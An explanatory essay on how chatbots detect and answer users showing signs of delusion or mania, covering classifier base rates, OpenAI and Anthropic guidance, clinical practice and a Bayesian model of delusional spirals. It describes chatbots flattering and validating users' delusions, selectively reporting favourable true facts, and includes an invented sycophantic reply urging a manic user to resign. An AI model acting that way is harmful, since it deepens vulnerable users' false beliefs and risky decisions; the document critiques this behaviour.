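People reading the same messages often disagree about whether they are delusional. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. When three members of Moore's team rated 20 messages for suicidal thoughts, kappa was 0.86. For delusional thinking, it was 0.53. The samples are tiny, but the gap makes sense because a user who wants to die may say so directly, while a user with a delusion won't describe it as one.

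In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) also found a kappa of 0.53 between human raters of users' messages. When they compared a language model's labels for these messages with the raters' most common verdict, precision was 0.67 and recall was 0.80. This means the raters rejected about a third of the messages the model flagged, and the model missed a fifth of the messages they considered delusional. Some of these errors may be the raters' own, and with human agreement this low, there is no clear standard for judging a classifier's accuracy.

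### How many users show signs

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 7 in every 10,000 weekly users (0.07%) showed possible signs of an emergency involving psychosis or mania, as did 1 in every 10,000 messages (0.01%). Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, 0.07% of which is about 560,000 people.

OpenAI cautioned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the result significantly, and that its estimates might change materially as its definitions and tools improved. It describes the signs only as "possible", and some of the same users also appear in its estimates for self-harm or emotional reliance. Raicu cites Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them. No outsider can check the figure of half a million people,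 though it is not obviously flattering.

OpenAI's estimate also looks low compared with the rates of these illnesses in the general population. Roughly 1 person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia and roughly 1 in 200 has bipolar disorder. Together that is about 0.8%, more than ten times OpenAI's share. This could mean that OpenAI's tools miss most of the people they are meant to find.

That may be true, but the figures measure different things. The population rates cover people with a diagnosis, which usually lasts for life, whereas OpenAI counts people who show signs of an emergency in a particular week. Many people with bipolar disorder are well for most of the year. If a tenth of people with either diagnosis were acutely ill in a given week (an illustrative figure), the expected share would be about 0.08%, close to OpenAI's estimate.

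The 0.07% could be lower than the population rates for other reasons. People who are ill may use ChatGPT for recipes and homework and never write about their symptoms, or they may use it less than other people do. Classifier errors could also lower the estimate by missing cases or raise it through false alarms. The population rates therefore give a reason to doubt the 0.07%, but they can't show how far off it is.

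Anthropic's nearest equivalent figure comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found "severe reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of the conversations they studied. Nicholls and colleagues call the two companies' rates comparable, but warn that the definitions are broad and the detection methods differ. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the two studies counted different things.

| | OpenAI | Sharma and colleagues |
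|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Users with possible signs of a psychosis or mania emergency | Conversations in which Claude confirmed delusional beliefs or gave fabricated information |
| Rate | 0.07% of weekly users | 0.076% of conversations |
| Data | ChatGPT use, published October 2025 | 1.5 million Claude conversations, 12–19 December 2025 |

Anthropic's rate depends on how Claude answers, so it would include a healthy user to whom Claude confidently gave invented facts, but not a user with severe psychosis whom Claude answered well. OpenAI's estimate depends on the user's messages, regardless of the quality of the answers. Neither percentage measures how many people a chatbot has made ill.

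Sharma and colleagues compared their rating model with human labels and report that more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's. Their scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so a conversation that a human rated moderate and the model rated severe would count towards that 95%. The 0.076% figure depends on the boundary between moderate and severe. The researchers advise against treating their rates as precise.

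### Why most alarms can be false

A classifier that looks for something very rare can be accurate by most standards and still be wrong nearly every time it flags a message. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 messages is truly concerning, which matches OpenAI's 0.01%, and that a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. About 92% of the messages it flags would then be false alarms.

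If 100 in every million messages are concerning, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Only around 8% of the flagged messages would be concerning. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise that share far more than catching the 10 missed messages, because it would remove about 500 false alarms.

OpenAI compares its detection task to testing for a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It accepts some false positives in order to catch a useful share of the real cases.

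The arithmetic also makes it unclear how OpenAI reached its own estimate of 0.01%. The imaginary classifier above would flag about 0.11% of messages, roughly eleven times the true rate. If OpenAI simply counted flagged messages, its tool must wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary messages, which would be remarkably good. Otherwise, OpenAI must have corrected for false alarms, for instance by having people check a sample. OpenAI's post doesn't give the precision or recall of its tools or describe any correction.

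High scores on a test set can hide this problem. *AI Psychosis* (2026) trained a classifier on Reddit posts, about 1,500 related to delusions and 1,500 others. It reached a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.88 on held-out posts, where delusion-related posts were common. These scores imply that it wrongly flags about 2% of ordinary posts, so in the imaginary million messages it would raise 88 true alarms and some 20,000 false ones. The paper built the classifier to score simulated conversations and did not propose screening real users with it, but a company that did so could not expect 94% of its alarms to be right.

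False alarms were common even in Moore and colleagues' logs, where delusions were not rare. Across all 28 features, their model applied 49 labels to a random sample of 280 messages, and a majority of human raters confirmed 19 of them. Moore and colleagues recommend their tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before people read the messages, and they do not claim it can tell delusional chat logs from others.

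A second, more careful check can remove many false alarms. Sharma and colleagues used a small model to discard conversations with little relevance and a larger one to rate the rest. The first step wrongly discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Developers can also wait for several flags in the same conversation, but this helps less than one might expect, because whatever caused one false alarm, such as a novel in progress, will probably cause another in the next message.

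### Hard cases

A believer who feels called by God and a manic patient who thinks they are a prophet can write nearly the same sentence. Moore and colleagues make an exception for common religions, which protects members of large faiths but leaves small or new ones to the labeller's judgement. Asking whether other people share the belief usually helps, because a grandiose delusion tends to give the believer a unique role. But a belief shared by a community can now also come from a chatbot. Nicholls and colleagues describe online "spiral" networks whose participants, estimated in the thousands, treat chatbot output about consciousness and spiritual awakening as revelation.

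Sharma and colleagues instructed their rating model to separate factual claims from interpretations. Telling a user that they were literally communicating with a divine consciousness counted as distorting reality, while telling them that their life had cosmic significance counted as a value judgement. This distinction is more useful than a list of forbidden topics, though many religious statements are both factual claims and interpretations.

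**Fiction and role play.** Moore and colleagues needed many rounds of revision before their model could reasonably separate role play from sincere statements. One of their participants started by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a character, and the wording of the messages may not have changed in any obvious way. A model can also mistake fiction for sincerity. Lee was played by a researcher, but nothing in his messages proves this, so a model could easily take him for a real man in serious trouble. The best clue is probably whether the story affects the user's real plans, for example if someone whose character can fly asks about the height of a nearby bridge.

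Many bereaved people sense the dead person's presence, talk to them or briefly hear their voice, and most of them are not ill. Moore and colleagues' example of delusional thinking is a user who insists on having met a woman, "actually her", twice since her death, but a widower might use similar words about a vivid dream. It matters whether the user means the meeting literally and what they expect to happen next. Sharma and colleagues found some users whose beliefs went well beyond grief, who thought that dead people were alive and stalking them.

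A user who really is being stalked may be the hardest case, because the conversation alone can't show whether the report is true. "I know they are monitoring my email" is classed as a persecutory delusion in the sample output for the audio diaries, but it could equally be an accurate report from someone whose former partner knows the password. Such a report is more credible if it involves a single suspect with a motive and evidence that another person could check, and less credible if it relies on coincidences and the list of conspirators keeps growing. None of these signs is decisive, because months of real stalking can make anyone suspicious of coincidences, and a person with a history of psychosis can also have a stalker.

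Someone with an unusual but sound idea can show the same enthusiasm, late nights and certainty that the experts have missed something as someone who is manic or delusional. Anthropic's exemption for reasonable disagreement is little help when the idea is new and in a specialised field, because the model may be unable to judge it. The user's reaction to an objection is some evidence. Someone who can name a result that would prove them wrong is less likely to be delusional, though plenty of healthy people defend their theories stubbornly. Being right doesn't rule out illness, since a person can have a good idea during a manic episode and still need sleep and medical care.

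### What each mistake costs

If the system misses a delusion, the model may go on treating it as true. Sharma and colleagues found users who had adopted false beliefs in conversation with Claude and then sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or lost money. Most of them said they still held the beliefs and expressed no regret, so a developer can't rely on users to report the mistake. The logs Moore and colleagues studied included those of a person who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious AIs and who died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

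A false alarm usually does less harm to one person, but it can still be serious. A stalking victim who reads that stress can make people feel watched may stop collecting evidence or decide that nobody will believe her. If the chatbot treats every good mood as a symptom, someone who has told it about their bipolar disorder may stop mentioning the diagnosis, and the model loses its most useful information. If the developer sends flagged conversations to human reviewers, a stranger reads private messages for no good reason.

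How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. The worked example produces about 1,000 false alarms for every 90 correct flags, or about eleven to one. That is tolerable if a flag only makes the model slower to agree and has it ask how the user has been sleeping, but not if each flag leads to a call to the police or a relative. It therefore makes sense to require little evidence for a small change in the model's replies and much stronger evidence for any action outside the conversation.

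## How the model is told to answer

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules and examples lead to much the same reply to a user who seems deluded or manic, though neither company gives its models a fixed script. In that reply, the model acknowledges the user's feelings, doesn't confirm the belief, and states what is true. It may then offer a way to calm down, suggest talking to a trusted person or a professional, and invite the user to keep talking.

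OpenAI's examples of such replies date from October 2025. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the Model Spec around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. His main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The newscaster and Iceland examples from 2025 also have obvious answers, since few people think a chatbot should invent hidden microphones.

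### OpenAI's aircraft example

In a harder case, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing and inserting their thoughts, and begs ChatGPT to help make it stop. OpenAI indicates that many messages came before this one but doesn't print them. The user's message begins "Yes, I totally noticed it", which sounds like a reply to a question, so ChatGPT may already have been asking about the aircraft. OpenAI's preferred reply is about 360 words long.

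ChatGPT begins by thanking the user and saying it wants to take this seriously because they are "clearly scared". The fear is real whatever is causing it, so the model can accept it without taking a position on the planes. People also tend to stop listening when someone skips over their fear to correct their facts. A clinician might worry only that a person who is certain about the planes could read "take this seriously" as agreement that the planes are dangerous.

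ChatGPT then flatly denies the belief: "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." After a long conversation in which the chatbot may have seemed to go along with the belief, the user could take a vaguer sentence as agreement. The denial covers only the theft and insertion of thoughts, which is impossible. There may well have been a plane over the house, and ChatGPT allows that what the user sees in the sky may still feel "unusual or unexplained".

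Clinicians would probably object most to the flat denial that aircraft can tamper with the user's mind. A person with this symptom feels the foreign thoughts arrive, so a stranger's assurance that this can't happen is weak evidence. The user may conclude that ChatGPT doesn't understand or that it is part of the plot. OpenAI is more cautious in the Model Spec, where the model tells a distressed user that it "can't tell you why" newscasters would single them out, but never denies that they do. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but the aircraft user is pleading for the experience to stop, and a plain denial might at least be comforting.

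ChatGPT next gives what it calls grounding steps. It tells the user to name five things they can see, four they can touch and three they can hear, then breathe in for four seconds and out for six, and put their feet firmly on the floor. Therapists use exercises like these for panic, flashbacks and dissociation. The exercises give a frightened person something to do straight away, which the user asked for. But they are meant to reduce fear, and there is little reason to expect them to weaken the belief. Listening for sounds could even backfire if the user hears an engine overhead, so the breathing is probably safer.

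The reply then explains that a frightened brain looks for patterns, and that this doesn't make the user "crazy". Therapists call this normalising. It reduces shame and gives the user an explanation they can accept without feeling insulted. But a person who has thought insertion for the first time needs a medical assessment soon. ChatGPT puts the experience down to stress and an "overloaded" brain, which may make it sound like something a few days of rest would cure.

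The reassurance also resembles the "You're not crazy" that Ms. A's chatbot told her in the case Pierre and colleagues describe. Her chatbot said this to support her belief, while ChatGPT's reassurance follows a denial. But ChatGPT tells the aircraft user that they are "paying very close attention", which is a questionable compliment for someone watching the sky for enemies.

ChatGPT asks whether the user would feel okay talking to a mental health professional, a friend or relative, or a doctor "if these thoughts keep scaring you". It also mentions 988, the American crisis line. Unlike a chatbot, someone in the room can see whether the user has slept or eaten and can take them to a hospital. Asking instead of ordering leaves the choice with a person who already feels controlled. A clinician would probably list the doctor first and remove the "if" clause, because the symptom needs attention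 even if it stops being frightening.

Mentioning a crisis line to someone who fears surveillance can reinforce that fear. Anthropic tells Claude not to make categorical claims about whether a helpline is confidential or involves the authorities, since this varies. If a model promised complete secrecy and the police then arrived, the user would have real evidence for their fear.

ChatGPT ends with "Let's keep talking" and asks which part feels most frightening. A person given only a phone number may feel dismissed at the worst moment. The question also directs the conversation towards the fear and away from the planes. The reply follows the Model Spec, in which OpenAI asks the model to help people feel heard rather than focus on "fixing" the problem.

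However, long sessions alone with a chatbot are part of how delusional spirals develop, and the user may be reading the reply at three in the morning. ChatGPT also tells them that they are "not alone in this conversation", though no other person is there, and offers to keep them safe, which it can't do. The Model Spec warns against unrealistic reassurances. OpenAI writes in *Helping people when they need it most* that its goal isn't to hold people's attention, but ending a message with an open question tends to do so.

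Anthropic tells Claude not to ask users to stay when they are ready to leave, and not to try to get another message out of them. Claude can still remain available. For the aircraft user, a better final question might be whether there is anyone in the house they could wake.

The reply is also too long. A terrified person, or one whose thoughts are disorganised, will struggle to take in its three headings and three lists. Clinicians in this situation use short sentences and present one idea at a time. A reply a quarter as long could still acknowledge the fear, deny the thought insertion once, suggest slow breathing and ask who is nearby.

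OpenAI has since moved in that direction for ordinary conversations. According to its release notes, an update in March 2026 reduced unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing", and another in May produced fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses. The notes don't connect either change with delusions. Shorter replies should help a frightened user, but a model that has learned to leave out caveats might also leave out the doubt that a deluded user needs to hear.

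### How clinicians talk about a delusion

Mental health staff commonly learn not to collude with a delusion or argue about it. A nurse who promises to search the ward for hidden cameras is colluding, because the search implies there may be some. Listing reasons nobody would film the patient is arguing. The patient has usually heard those reasons before and has answers ready, and each round of defending the belief reinforces it.

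A nurse who avoids both might answer, "I don't think there are cameras here, but I can see you're frightened, and I'd like to help you get some sleep." The nurse disagrees once, as a personal opinion, and then moves to a problem that both of them want to solve. ChatGPT's denial in the aircraft example has similar content but is stated as a general law, which is easier to hear as the start of an argument.

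Cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis (CBTp) is based on the same attitude. The therapist spends the early sessions learning how the belief began and what it stops the patient from doing. They agree on a goal, such as going to the shops again, without having to agree on whether the neighbours are spies. The therapist then asks how sure the patient is of the belief, as a percentage, and what else could explain what they have noticed.

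Later the therapist and patient test the belief together. Someone who thinks everybody on the bus stares at them might look up during a journey and count how many people are staring. If their certainty falls from 90% to 70% and they start taking the bus again, the therapy has helped, even though they still hold the belief.

OpenAI's approved reply to the calm newscaster user borrows from this method by asking about times when the pattern didn't hold. The model asks this in its first reply, whereas a therapist would usually ask after several meetings and could then help the patient keep a record and review it a week later. A user who responds with five more coincidences can easily draw the model into the debate that clinicians try to avoid.

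NICE, which writes guidelines for the health service in England, recommends offering CBTp to everyone with psychosis or schizophrenia, in at least 16 one-to-one sessions and normally alongside antipsychotic medication. When the psychiatrist Sameer Jauhar and his colleagues pooled the trials in 2014, they found a modest average improvement in overall symptoms of about a third of a standard deviation, so the average patient in therapy did better than roughly 63% of the comparison patients. The effect was about half as large in trials whose assessors didn't know who had received the therapy.

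Newer versions that focus on one kind of delusion may work better. Daniel Freeman's group at Oxford treated people with persistent persecutory delusions by helping them relearn that they were safe, partly by going into situations they feared. In a trial of 130 patients published in 2021, this reduced patients' conviction in their delusions more than the same number of sessions of befriending, which is friendly conversation about neutral subjects such as sport or the news.

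Befriending is the comparison treatment closest to what a chatbot can offer. Tom Sensky and his colleagues published an earlier British trial with 90 patients in 2000, in which patients improved by similar amounts with CBTp and befriending during nine months of treatment. Nine months later, the CBTp patients had kept improving, while the befriended patients had lost some of their gains. Pleasant talk that doesn't address the delusion may therefore help for a while, at least when a person provides it.

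All these trials tested whole courses of treatment, so they can't show how a single sentence affects a frightened person. The advice neither to collude nor to argue is sensible, but it rests mostly on clinical experience. A developer who writes "clinically informed" replies is therefore relying more on good judgement than on proof that such replies work.

### What carries over to a chatbot

The manner carries over best, because a model can be calm and brief, accept the fear, disagree once and return to something practical without knowing the patient. It may even have an advantage, since it doesn't get tired or offended when someone keeps repeating themselves.

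But a model lacks most of what makes this approach work for a clinician. A psychiatrist who has known a patient for years may recognise that his belief about the planes returns whenever he stops taking his tablets. A model usually can't tell whether a belief is ten years old or began last night, which matters because a sudden first episode can have a physical cause, such as an infection or a drug. The psychiatrist can also examine the patient, call a relative and see him again within days, while ChatGPT can only recommend that somebody else do these things.

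Claude's instructions also differ from clinical practice in how to assess risk. Clinicians ask deluded patients directly whether they are thinking of suicide, whether voices are giving them orders, and whether they plan to confront anyone. Anthropic tells Claude not to ask such questions. A likely reason is that an assessment is only useful if the person asking can act on the answer. Claude may therefore not learn that a user intends to take a knife to a neighbour's home unless the user volunteers it.

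In a survey by the American Psychological Association, 94% of psychologists said that today's chatbots can't treat conditions with enough nuance, and 97% said that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs. Psychologists have a professional interest in the answer, and these opinions concern treatment, whereas OpenAI's reply only has to avoid making things worse and get the person to someone who can treat them.

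Gentle questions are most likely to help people who are not yet fully convinced. Girgis, a psychosis specialist interviewed in the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, has worked with people in the early, or "prodromal", stage, who mostly have attenuated (weaker) delusions. Someone who half suspects that newscasters know their thoughts can still consider coincidence as an explanation. If they have been certain for months, a chatbot's question will probably do little, and the suggestion to see a doctor is the most useful part of the reply.

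### Mania

In mania, a user's plans are often more dangerous than their beliefs. A manic person can write nothing false and still empty a savings account, resign from a good job or set off on a long drive without having slept. The model therefore has to address what the user is about to do.

NICE advises staff to provide people with mania a calm environment with little stimulation and to advise them not to make important decisions until they have recovered. Medication is the main treatment for the manic episode, while talking therapies are mostly for bipolar depression and preventing relapse. A chatbot can try to delay harm and encourage the person to see a doctor, but it can't be expected to talk anyone out of mania. Some clinicians agree on a rule with patients while they are well, such as waiting two days and asking two people before any large purchase. A chatbot can suggest the same rule,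 but it can't control the person's access to money.

A clever new idea at four in the morning gives a manic user another reason to stay up, so it helps to keep replies short and slightly dull. Manic users need sleep, so inviting them to keep talking is also riskier than it is with the aircraft user, who is frightened and may need company.

People who feel wonderful often see no reason to keep taking a mood stabiliser, but stopping lithium suddenly carries a high risk of another episode. If a user asks for help with a plan to come off lithium by the weekend, the model shouldn't write one. It also shouldn't just tell them to keep taking the tablets, because they may be having a serious side effect. The best short answer is to advise them to contact their prescriber before changing anything, or today if they have already stopped.

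OpenAI's approved reply to the sleepless user who wants to fly to Iceland never mentions the flights. The user may assume the model overlooked the request and ask again, or may open a travel website. Telling the user that the model won't search for flights tonight would be more honest and would give them a reason to wait.

The following two answers are invented examples. A user has been awake for three nights and has designed a chain of unstaffed hotels for forty countries. They want a resignation letter and a loan application tonight.

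A harmful answer might read: "This is an extraordinary vision, and your energy is exactly what great founders have. Here are your resignation letter and a loan application for the first ten hotels. Shall we write to investors while you're on a roll?"

A better reply might read: "You sound excited about this. I'm worried that you've been awake for three nights, because that can make a risky decision feel certain. I won't write the letter or the loan application tonight, and the idea will still be there after you've slept. I'd like you to call a doctor today and tell them how long you've been awake. Is there someone you trust who could be with you this evening?"

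The better answer mentions the missing sleep, which the user reported and can't easily dispute, and makes no diagnosis. It also doesn't judge the hotel idea, since an argument about business models would keep the user up all night. The model refuses to help with the two steps that would be hard to undo. If the user is healthy, with a new baby and a sound plan, the mistake delays them by a day and causes some irritation. If they are manic, the answer may still fail, because they can write the letter themselves in ten minutes.

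### Objections to scripted concern

Parts of OpenAI's example replies are scripted, and people can usually tell when they are getting a script. In the Model Spec, the distressed newscaster user receives two sentences about crisis services that also appear, word for word, in the reply to someone who asks for painless ways to die, although the newscaster user hasn't mentioned death. A person with schizophrenia who writes about their voices every week would soon know those sentences by heart and might stop mentioning the voices.

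OpenAI seems aware of the danger of formulaic replies. Its examples of violations include a reply to a suicidal user that opens with "I am not a therapist" and moves straight to a phone number, and another that cheerfully reminds the user that life has many great things to offer. But the examples are single replies, so they don't cover what the model should do the tenth time the concern comes up. A clinician would mention the crisis line once, then ask about the help the person already has. The risk of sounding formulaic is a good reason to vary the wording and respond to what the user wrote, but not to drop the concern.

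A more serious worry is that disagreement drives users to a more agreeable system. Many ChatGPT users were attached to GPT-4o, and when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, they protested until the company brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left the API unchanged at that time, so other companies could keep offering it in their own apps. Anyone determined to find a chatbot that agrees with them can probably do so.

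Going along with a delusion even a little, to keep the user's trust and steer them towards help later, is risky. Clinicians work hard to keep a patient's trust and let many strange statements pass without comment, but that is different from confirming them. The chat logs from 2025 show what happened when chatbots kept users' trust by agreeing. A model that waits for the right moment to disagree may never get one, because the user can close the app at any time.

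Not everyone who leaves goes looking for agreement. Allan Brooks took his theory to Gemini, which helped him give it up. Ms. A kept using ChatGPT after it became harder to manipulate. These are only two people, and a developer can't see where its former users go, so nobody knows how often a firm reply sends someone to a worse chatbot.

Critics can also object that such replies protect the company more than the user. A long message with a helpline, a disclaimer and three mentions of professional support looks good in court even if the user stopped reading after the second line. OpenAI records when users send messages, so it could test part of this by checking whether people who write through the night log off sooner after short replies or long ones.

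## Conspiracy theories and grand discoveries

Advice to see a doctor suits a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, but not the much larger group who think that NASA faked the moon landings or that they have found a mistake in Einstein's work. In surveys that the political scientists Eric Oliver and Thomas Wood published in 2014, about half of Americans agreed with at least one conspiracy theory. Roughly 0.8% of people have schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, so even if all of them believed in a conspiracy theory, they would make up fewer than one in fifty believers.

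The belief alone is therefore poor evidence that someone is ill, so the model has to judge the evidence for the claim and allow that it may be true. In 1972 Martha Mitchell, the wife of President Nixon's campaign director, told reporters that the campaign was involved in illegal activity. Nixon's aides told people that she drank and was unwell, but she was largely right about what became the Watergate scandal. Psychologists now call it the "Martha Mitchell effect" when a clinician mistakes a true but improbable story for a delusion.

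Anthropic has moved towards this view in its instructions. Its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German-language page with the English prompt of 1 September, tells Claude to avoid claims about anyone's mental state or motives, including the user's. The stated reason is that Claude depends on what the user writes and can't verify it. Claude can still raise concerns about what the user has written, such as a theory with no evidence.

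A claimed discovery is often easier to test than a conspiracy theory. Suppose a user says they have found a fast way to factor very large numbers, which would break much of the encryption on the internet. The model can give them one of the published challenge numbers that nobody has factored and ask for the factors. The user should check the answer by multiplying the factors in ordinary software, because a sycophantic chatbot may invent a successful result. Similarly, a new theory of gravity should at least predict, as Einstein's does, the extra 43 arcseconds per century by which Mercury's orbit turns.

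Conspiracy theories are harder to test because a believer can treat missing evidence as proof of a cover-up. A chatbot can still ask how many people would have had to keep quiet, whether independent records exist, and what finding would count against the theory, and it can do so without assessing the user's mental health.

### Anthropic's clause on evaluating theories

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic gave Claude a separate instruction for such cases, placed directly before the clause on mania and psychosis. Under this instruction, Claude "critically evaluates any theories, claims, and ideas presented to it". If a theory is dubious, incorrect, ambiguous or unverifiable, Claude should respectfully point out its flaws, factual errors or lack of evidence, and should not call a wrong theory true just to be polite. In the same prompt, Anthropic told Claude never to open a reply by calling an idea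 good, fascinating or profound.

This clause doesn't require signs of illness, so it could take effect much earlier than the clause on psychosis. Someone who presents a new kind of mathematics in their first message should get a critical answer in the first reply, while they are still only curious.

Anthropic also told Claude to distinguish literal claims from metaphors. It gave continental philosophy, religious texts, literature and psychoanalytic theory as examples of figurative thinking, which Claude can discuss critically while acknowledging that it isn't literal. If Claude can't tell which kind of claim a user is making, it can assess the claim both ways. "Everything is vibration" may be a harmless way to talk about music or meditation. If the user goes on to say that the right frequency will cure their cancer, that is a medical claim, and Claude should say there is no evidence for it.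 The distinction matters in long conversations because a user can start with a metaphor and come to believe it literally while still using the same words.

By grouping religious texts with literature in this clause, Anthropic takes sides against believers who read their scripture literally. Claude is also supposed to present its critiques as its own opinion, which is a polite way to discuss an interpretation of Jung but understates a plain factual error, such as a mistake about the Earth's shape.

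The clause was in the published prompts only briefly. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4* (2025) dates the prompt with the full clause to 5 August 2025, the day after OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had missed signs of delusion. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) gives the same date for that model's prompt. By October 2025, Anthropic had published prompts without the clause for two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

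| Published prompt | Date | Clause on evaluating theories | Clause on mania and psychosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Autumn 2025 | No | Yes |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | No | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | No | Yes |
| Opus 5 | 24 July and 9 November 2026 | No | Yes |

The wording may survive in prompts Anthropic doesn't publish. For current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, while chats with web search turned on use other versions. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, also found that Claude could describe rules for ending a conversation that were missing from the published text. An unofficial page, *Claude Opus 4.6*, reproduces a February 2026 prompt with the old wording on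 theories, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed that the copy is accurate.

Anthropic has not said why it dropped the clause from the published prompts. Most likely, it now relies on training to produce the same behaviour, which would make the instruction unnecessary. Anthropic may also have wanted to keep the chatbot from criticising ideas needlessly, since most users who share an idea are neither ill nor badly wrong.

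Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) reproduces the July 2026 prompt, which still contains some related instructions. Claude should be willing to push back and be honest, though kindly. If someone asks for the best case for a disputed position, including a factual one, Claude should present the case its defenders would make and end with the opposing views or the disputed facts. A user who asks for the case that the moon landing was faked should therefore get the objections too. By November, Anthropic had added an instruction to state settled facts plainly, in a passage about politicians and parties. But the published prompt no longer contains an instruction to examine an ordinary user's theory critically when the user hasn't asked for an assessment.

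### OpenAI's rules on truth and steering

OpenAI's Model Spec addresses the same issue in its parts on truth-seeking. Under the 2025 editions, the model should help users reach their own conclusions, present accurate information, and give each view attention in proportion to the support for it. A theory with no good evidence shouldn't get half the answer for the sake of balance. The model also must not pursue its own agenda by steering the user.

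The aims of being truthful and not steering users conflict when a user sincerely believes something false. Suppose a user writes that NASA faked the moon landings and that they want to convince their children. A model that followed only the first aim might keep arguing until the user gave up the idea, while one that followed only the second might call the claim one of several perspectives and help the user present it to their children.

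OpenAI leaned towards the second approach in its first Model Spec, of May 2024, which had a section headed "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In its example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the model first states the scientific consensus. When the user calls this a lie, the approved answer is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the model isn't there to persuade them. Critics pointed out that this treated the shape of the Earth as a matter of taste. By February 2025, OpenAI had replaced the section with the present one on seeking the truth together.

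The conflict is smaller if steering means choosing what to tell people for its effect on them. OpenAI's examples of steering include hiding relevant facts and emphasising or omitting some viewpoints. A model that says clearly that astronauts landed on the moon, explains how we know, and answers the user's objections isn't steering in this sense, even if the user changes their mind. It would be steering if it left out an awkward fact because that fact might encourage the user. It remains unclear how often the model should raise the subject again after the user has heard and rejected the evidence.

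The rule on steering covers only a model's own agenda, so it doesn't apply when a sycophantic model picks facts to suit the user's. OpenAI covers that case in its rule against sycophancy, under which the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. A believer and a sceptic who ask about the same theory should get the same facts. Developers can test this fairly easily by asking a question both ways and comparing the answers.

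### How true statements can feed a spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that even a chatbot that never stated a falsehood could lead users into a delusional spiral. They built a mathematical model of a user talking to a chatbot biased towards validating the user's claims. The user is an ideal Bayesian, who gives a claim a probability and adjusts it exactly as probability theory requires when new evidence arrives.

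In the model, even this user can become dangerously confident in a false belief, and the chatbot's sycophancy helps cause this. The effect persists when the chatbot can't make up false claims, and also when the user knows that it might be sycophantic.

A Bayesian updates with this rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

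This example is much simpler than Chandra and colleagues' model, and its numbers are invented. A user thinks their physics theory has a 10% chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 9. The theory is wrong, but some of the many true findings relevant to it favour it by coincidence. If the theory were right, 60% of the relevant findings would favour it, but because it is wrong, only 40% do. A favourable finding therefore multiplies the user's odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and an unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. After one favourable finding, the odds are 1.5 to 9, or about 14%.

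An impartial chatbot reports one finding at random in each turn. Over 20 turns the user can expect about 8 favourable findings and 12 unfavourable ones. The favourable findings cancel eight of the unfavourable ones, and each of the remaining four divides the odds by 1.5, so the user's confidence falls from 10% to about 2%.

A sycophantic chatbot looks at five new findings in each turn and reports a favourable one if it can. All five are unfavourable only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), so the user hears a favourable finding in about 92% of turns. Over 20 turns, that means about 18 favourable findings and 2 unfavourable ones. The odds the user gives to a false theory grow by a factor of 1.5¹⁶, or about 657, and end at roughly 73 to 1, which makes the user almost 99% sure of it.

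Every finding in this conversation was true, and the user did the arithmetic correctly. The only mistake was assuming that the chatbot had picked the findings at random. So a ban on false statements isn't enough. Someone could check each claim against a textbook, find no errors, and become more confident as a result.

Warning users about sycophancy only partly protects them. Suppose a user knows both methods of choosing findings and thinks the chatbot is equally likely to use either. In a typical conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, two of the 20 findings would be unfavourable. These would lower the user's confidence in the theory from 10% to below 1%, because a chatbot that hides bad news reports it only when it has nothing else to report. But in about one conversation in five, all 20 findings would be favourable. The user's confidence would then rise from 10% to about 31%, since a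 long run of good news could mean either that the chatbot is flattering them or that the theory is right.

Real users know far less than this about how a chatbot chooses what to tell them. The usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes does little to help them here, because none of the findings is a mistake.

Chandra and colleagues' result comes from a model and simulations, so it can't show how often real people spiral. The model also leaves out other sources of information. People can ask a friend or a second chatbot, as Allan Brooks did. But real people, unlike an ideal Bayesian, tend to look for evidence that agrees with them, which could make them more vulnerable. The result does rule out the idea that only irrational people are at risk.

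A rule against sycophancy therefore has to cover which facts the model selects as well as whether they are true. If a user asks only for evidence in favour of their theory, the model should add the strongest evidence against it. Anthropic's instruction to end a one-sided case with the opposing view has this effect, but only when the user asks for such a case. More often, a user talks about their theory for weeks and the model selects what to mention each time.

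### Experiments with believers

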